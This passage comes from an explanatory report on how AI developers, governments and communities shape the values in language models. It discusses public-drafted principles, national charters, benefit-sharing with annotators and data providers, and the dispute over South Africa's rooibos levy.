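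The public can also help write principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic asked about a thousand people to propose and vote on rules for a model. They produced 75 principles, about half of which overlapped with the company's own, and put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less bias. But the participants were all American, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out. Anthropic's earlier principles had dealt with the rest of the world partly by telling the model to avoid answers that a non-Western audience might find offensive. That instruction treats billions of people as though they would object to the same things.

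Some countries want to write their own principles for AI models. *Apertus* (2025) presents an open Swiss model with a charter based on values in the country's constitution, such as neutrality, federalism and multilingualism. Its developers surveyed Swiss residents and concluded that the charter captures shared values. Agreement with principles this broad doesn't show much about how people want a model to handle hard cases, since a Swiss doctor and a Swiss herbalist could both approve of neutrality and still want different answers about periwinkle tea.

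*Living constitutions* (2026) sketches a Danish version. It would start from a 2016 survey in which 300,000 Danes ranked the welfare society, freedom and trust as their top values, turn those values into norms, and treat Danish and European law as a minimum that the model must respect. This costs far less than collecting 100,000 comparisons, and outsiders can read and dispute the result. But in a country that punishes homosexuality, the same method would require the model to respect that law, regardless of how gay people there had answered the survey.

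## Would benefit-sharing change whose values are represented?

Paying people for their data does not by itself change what a model learns from them. A provider can receive money, control over how others use its data, or influence on the model's behaviour without receiving the other two. South Africa's agreement on rooibos tea brought money and recognition to two Indigenous peoples, but also started arguments about who could speak for them. Any government or council that spoke for a country's annotators would face similar arguments.

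### Money, control and influence

Suppose a model answers every question about periwinkle tea by telling people to see a doctor. If a fund then pays the healers in Madagascar 10,000 dollars, the answer stays the same, because training adjusts a model to its data and reward scores, and the payment appears in neither. Higher wages for annotators have the same limit. A group that supplies a tenth of the comparisons still supplies a tenth after its pay doubles, and that share was too small to change the preferred answer in the earlier pooled-preference example.

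Giving the healers control over their unpublished notes may not change the answer either. They could refuse to license the notes, but the developer would still have travel blogs and medical articles about the healers.

People gain influence over a model when they write training examples, judge answers, draft principles or test the model, even if they are unpaid. About 3,000 volunteers from 119 countries wrote or corrected about 204,000 prompts and answers for Aya, a project led by the research arm of the AI company Cohere. The collection, released in 2024, covers 65 languages, including Malagasy, and Cohere used it to train a multilingual model. The volunteers had some influence on that model but get no royalties, and the open licence lets anyone reuse their work.

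| What the healers receive | Example | Effect on the answer about periwinkle tea |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 10,000 dollars from a fund | None |
| Control | The right to withhold their notes | Often none; the model may know less about their practice |
| Influence | A test the model must pass before release | The developer has to change an answer that fails |

A contract can connect the three. The healers could license their notes on condition that the developer pays them and lets them test the model. Their power to refuse would give them influence only if the developer wanted the notes enough to accept those terms.

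### How benefit-sharing could widen representation

Payments could fund new data. In 2023, Jean Maillard and colleagues at Meta described paying professionals to translate about 6,000 sentences into each of 39 languages that had little training data. Adding these sentences clearly improved machine translation, even where developers already had larger but lower-quality collections or millions of synthetic sentences. At an assumed $4 a sentence, 6,000 sentences would cost $24,000 per language. The $10,000 a year that each language received under the earlier scarcity rule would pay for 2,500 sentences a year.

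Speakers can also find faults that a developer would miss. Julia Kreutzer and colleagues had volunteers check 205 web-crawled collections, each in one language, and at least 15 contained no usable text. A developer that counted only files and tokens would have thought those languages were covered.

Asking for consent may make people more willing to contribute. *The Rooibos Benefit Sharing Agreement* (Schroeder, Chennells and colleagues, 2019) reports that leaders of the San, an Indigenous people of southern Africa, had concluded that most research on their communities was neither requested nor useful. The San issued their own code of research ethics in 2017. Te Hiku Media quickly succeeded in collecting Māori speech, which fits the idea that people contribute more to a project they trust, but nobody has compared the same community with and without a consent rule.

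A contract could also require community testing. For example, Malagasy nurses and healers could write 200 questions, and the developer could release the model in Malagasy only if these testers accepted 90 percent of its answers. This would give them more influence than a royalty would. NOODL, the African data licence, lets providers ask for a role in developing a system, which could include such tests. NOODL has no published results yet.

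These projects mostly show that a model can learn a language better, which is different from learning its speakers' values. In the survey experiments, asking a model a question in the local language barely moved its answers towards local opinion. Training on six thousand sentences translated from English may teach a model Malagasy grammar but give it no information about what Malagasy people believe.

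### How consent rules could narrow it

The history of JW300 supports the opposite case. This collection of translated texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website covered more than 300 languages and was among the largest sources available for many African languages. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, used it to build early translation systems. A legal review then found that the website's terms forbade this kind of copying. The Jehovah's Witnesses refused permission, and researchers lost a source they could not easily replace.

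The refusal came from a religious publisher, so speakers of these languages lost data through a decision they had no part in. JW300 also shows that data in a language can poorly represent its speakers' values, since a model trained on the dataset would have learned many languages from one denomination's magazines.

A permit can cost about the same for a small language as for a large one. Suppose supporting Malagasy would earn a developer 3,000 dollars beyond its other costs. The developer would include the language if the text were free, but if permission cost 5,000 dollars, including it would lose 2,000 dollars and the developer would probably leave it out. The same 5,000 dollars would not change its plans for English. A standard contract that cost 500 dollars to complete would solve this problem without removing the right to refuse.

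Refusal has a less obvious drawback. If the healers withhold their own account of their work, the model still learns about them from tourists, missionaries and doctors, so most of what it learns about the community comes from outsiders.

### When refusal is reasonable

A community may still prefer being poorly represented in a model to handing over its knowledge. Some stories are meant only for particular listeners or seasons, and a chatbot cannot reliably follow such rules. A model trained on a healer's unpublished remedy could reveal it to a drug company that never meets the healer. Better speech recognition helps people dictate messages, but it also helps police search recorded calls. The community may understand these risks better than a developer that wants to serve it.

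Poor representation can be harmful too. In 2025 Wikimedia decided to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia after its administrator warned that people who did not speak the language had filled it with faulty machine translations. Models that learn Greenlandic from such pages reproduce the mistakes. Good text from speakers could help, but a developer that adds a language with too little good text may do more damage than one that leaves the language out.

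People who refuse to supply data may still have to use the models. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that Western AI systems could become as hard to avoid as the internet, while most countries could not afford to build their own. People would then have to work within another culture's assumptions even if nobody intended to impose them. If a Malagasy clinic uses a foreign chatbot, for example, its patients will get the chatbot's advice even if the healers have kept their notes out of the training data.

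This is a good reason to treat the two decisions separately. The healers could keep their remedies out of the training data and still test the model's answers to patients about healers. A rule that offered influence only to communities that handed over data would force the healers to choose between withholding their remedies and having a say in those answers.

### Who spoke for rooibos

Treaties leave governments much of the decision about who speaks for a community. In August 2026 the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity expressed concern at governments' "moderate progress" in carrying out the Nagoya Protocol's provisions on traditional knowledge. The draft decision that governments were considering only invited them to ensure that Indigenous peoples and local communities could participate fully, for example by developing their own protocols for dealing with users.

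South Africa's rooibos agreement shows why this matters. People around the world drink tea made from rooibos, a shrub that grows in the Cederberg mountains north of Cape Town. Wynberg (2020), in *Rooibos*, recounts that critics accused Nestlé of biopiracy in 2010 for filing patents on uses of the plant without the required agreements. That September, the South African San Council claimed rights for the San as the primary holders of knowledge about rooibos.

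The tea industry replied that people had traded rooibos for about 150 years, long before the Convention on Biological Diversity, and that selling tea was not research. The second point would have been strong under the Nagoya Protocol, but South Africa's Biodiversity Act also covers the sale of an unchanged plant if the use draws on traditional knowledge. A study for the government found no evidence against the claim of the San and the Khoi, a herding people with a similar history in the region.

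The San Council had already invited the Khoi leadership to join forces in 2012, and they agreed to split any benefits equally. According to Schroeder and colleagues, the San leaders knew of a project in Chiapas, Mexico, that had collapsed because several Maya groups could not agree. The negotiations still took until 2019. The industry could pay a large commercial law firm, while the San's lawyer worked mostly for free and their council employed one or two people.

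The agreement sets a levy of 1.5 percent of the farm-gate price, which is what processors pay growers for unprocessed rooibos. Nearly all rooibos passes through about ten processors, so the government can collect the levy from them without working out whose ancestors held which knowledge. Sowetan (2022) reported the first payment that July. According to the Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *Payment of benefits from rooibos to San and Khoi communities a milestone*, the San and Khoi trusts each received 6,138,961 rand. At 1.5 percent, the total of about 12.3 million rand implies that processors had bought about 820 million rand of rooibos.

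Small-scale farmers in the Cederberg also had a claim. Many descend from the Khoi and San, enslaved people and European settlers, and their families helped develop rooibos as a crop. One farmers' cooperative complained in 2012 that the talks excluded the "true knowledge bearers". Schroeder and colleagues say that the farming communities had elected representatives in the Khoi delegation by 2013. Wynberg, Bam-Hutchison and Ives (2025), in *SA’s small-scale rooibos tea growers not benefitting enough*, object that many farmers took no part and the final agreement includes farmers only through the Khoi council.

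Both accounts can be true, since a delegation can include elected farmers while many other farmers feel that nobody speaks for them. Each account comes from people close to one side. San representatives and their lawyer helped write the first, and academics who have worked with the farmers for decades wrote the second.

The farmers' share is small. Wynberg and colleagues put the levy at about 700,000 dollars a year and the farmers' share at 5 percent, or 35,000 dollars. Wynberg counted about 200 small producers trading rooibos, so an equal split would give each 175 dollars. These farmers grow about 2 percent of the crop, so if processors recovered the whole levy by paying growers less, the farmers would lose 14,000 dollars, leaving about 105 dollars each.

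The agreement also changed little about who controls the industry. White farmers cultivate about 93 percent of the planted area, and the processors promised only to explore benefits other than money. The San and Khoi councils agreed to support the marketing of rooibos in general. *How Access and Benefit Sharing Entrenches Inequity* (Wynberg, Ives and Bam, 2023) presents the case as a warning about benefit-sharing as a whole. One agreement is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and a tea levy could hardly have redistributed land. But the case shows that a provider can receive regular payments without gaining much say over the business that makes them.

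### Disputes after the payment

The first payment led to new quarrels. In *Khoi and San communities to earn over R12 million from rooibos*, Marais quotes Collin Louw, secretary general of the San Council, who complained of infighting and said that "money destroys people". The councils had not yet finished their rules for distributing the money. The Khoi trust planned to require a formal business plan from each community that applied, which would favour communities with someone who can write one.

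The larger dispute is about the Khoi council itself, which President Nelson Mandela's government set up in 1999. Natural Justice, which was the council's legal adviser, describes it in *The Rooibos Access and Benefit-sharing Agreement* as representing five groupings, including the Griqua and the Nama, with the government's recognition. Wynberg and colleagues found that some farmers who identify as Khoi-San do not accept the council's authority, and that others identify instead with a "Coloured" heritage (an apartheid-era category).

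Khoisan (2026), the editor of a community newsletter, reports that most groups at a 2025 convention of Khoi and San communities supported restructuring and expanding the council to make it more representative and let communities choose its leaders directly. Trapido (2026), in *Identity, equity, clarity — and a cup of tea*, also sees a need for more transparency in the agreements on rooibos and two other South African plants, honeybush and buchu.

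The San and Khoi probably could not have won the levy without the state. Researchers commissioned by the government told the industry to negotiate or risk losing its licence to operate, and officials brought the parties together for years. But the government had also helped create one of the two councils that received the money. The power to make an industry pay also lets a state decide who receives the money. The Cali Fund reserves half its money for Indigenous peoples and local communities, and the same problem could arise where governments handle that money.

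### When a government speaks for annotators

With preference data, a mistake about who speaks for a population would affect the data as well as the payments. Suppose a developer asks Madagascar's government to find annotators who can represent the country, and a ministry picks them. On some question about criticising officials, 60 percent of the public prefers the cautious answer, but 95 percent of the ministry's annotators do. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the cautious answer would lead by 2.94 in score, instead of the 0.41 that a representative sample would give. The developer would see an apparent near-consensus, because only 5 percent of the annotators would represent the 40 percent of the public who disagreed.

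Governments already try to shape models' values. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and a 2024 technical standard calls for developers to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. In the United States, a July 2025 order directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Both governments acted without a benefit-sharing treaty, but a treaty that made states the providers of preference data would give every member a similar opportunity to influence models' values.

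Chinese chatbots often repeat the official position on Taiwan or refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen killings. Yet the two Chinese models in the earlier survey comparison fell in the self-expression half of the map, with the American ones. A government can probably change a model's answers on the subjects it tests without bringing the rest of the model's behaviour closer to its people's views.

An elected government may have a better claim to speak for its people than a company in California does, but it usually represents the majority that elected it, and preference data already tends to favour majorities. Gwagwa and Mollema suggest that smaller countries pool their interests to negotiate with powerful states and companies. They also want companies and civil society to take part alongside governments. Pooling could give Madagascar more bargaining power, but it would not settle who speaks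 for the people within the country.

In the rooibos contract, the two councils warrant that they represent every group they know of that may hold knowledge of the plant. AI developers would probably want a similar clause, because it protects the company if somebody complains later, but it does not make the councils representative. A developer could check whether an official group of annotators is representative by having an independent survey organisation draw a random sample and comparing the two groups' choices. Annotators would also need anonymity, or dissenters might choose the answer the ministry wants.

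### More direct ways to influence a model

The simplest direct route is a quota. A developer could promise that a certain share of its annotators will come from each country or community. The evidence for quotas alone is weak because experience with the PRISM dataset showed that varied annotators teach a model little if the answers they compare are alike. A quota therefore needs to be paired with a requirement that annotators see answers that really differ.

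Another approach lets the public write the principles. In Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI experiment, American participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that four of its authors then turned this input into principles for the model. How they worded the principles could matter as much as the votes.

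*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The organisers partly guarded against this by favouring statements supported by groups with different opinions. That protects a minority from principles it dislikes, but it also removes the questions on which people disagree most. Neither the statements that put the common good above individual rights nor those that put individual liberty first made the list. The model kept whatever it had learned elsewhere about this contrast, which is close to what the survey map measures.

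The model trained on the public's principles was less biased than the one trained on Anthropic's, and it more often reframed questions on contentious topics positively instead of refusing to answer. However, the two models had similar results on a test of political opinions.

The experiment compared whole models, so it could not show which principles had worked. *C3AI* (2025) tested how far a model follows a particular principle, which it noted nobody had yet investigated. Its models followed principles about what to avoid fairly well but had trouble with principles about what to do. Anthropic's participants had mostly written the second kind, so training may have weakened their influence.

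Later efforts have involved more countries or tried to measure agreement more closely. In 2025 OpenAI asked over 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge model answers and compared their views with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and rejected other suggestions, keeping the final decision for itself. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) had Americans agree on goals for conversations about mental health, which experts turned into rules for scoring models' answers. The scores came close to experts' own judgements, but the experiment did not train a model to give better answers.

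The remaining option is for a community or country to run its own model. Te Hiku's speech recogniser shows that this can work for a language, but there is less evidence that it works for values. Many regional models are built on foreign ones. Singapore's SEA-LION, for example, has used Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of their base model's leanings until they are trained on very many preference comparisons. The PLURAL project produced answers that people in India, Brazil and Japan judged more representative, but its data came from existing surveys, so local training data may have mattered more than local control.

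| Route | Who makes the final choice | Evidence that it changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas for annotators | The developer, which selects the answers and combines the judgements | Weak alone; stronger in small models when the answers clearly differ |
| Public input into principles | The developer, which edits the principles and trains the model | Less bias and fewer refusals in one American experiment; little change in political opinions |
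| Locally governed model | The local institution | Good for speech recognition; little direct evidence for values |

A local model gives its owners the most control, but it influences only the people who use it. If most Malagasy speakers kept using a foreign chatbot, even a Malagasy model that reflected their views perfectly would change few of the answers they receive. And if a ministry ran the local model, healers who disagreed with the ministry would still need a way to challenge the model's answers about them.
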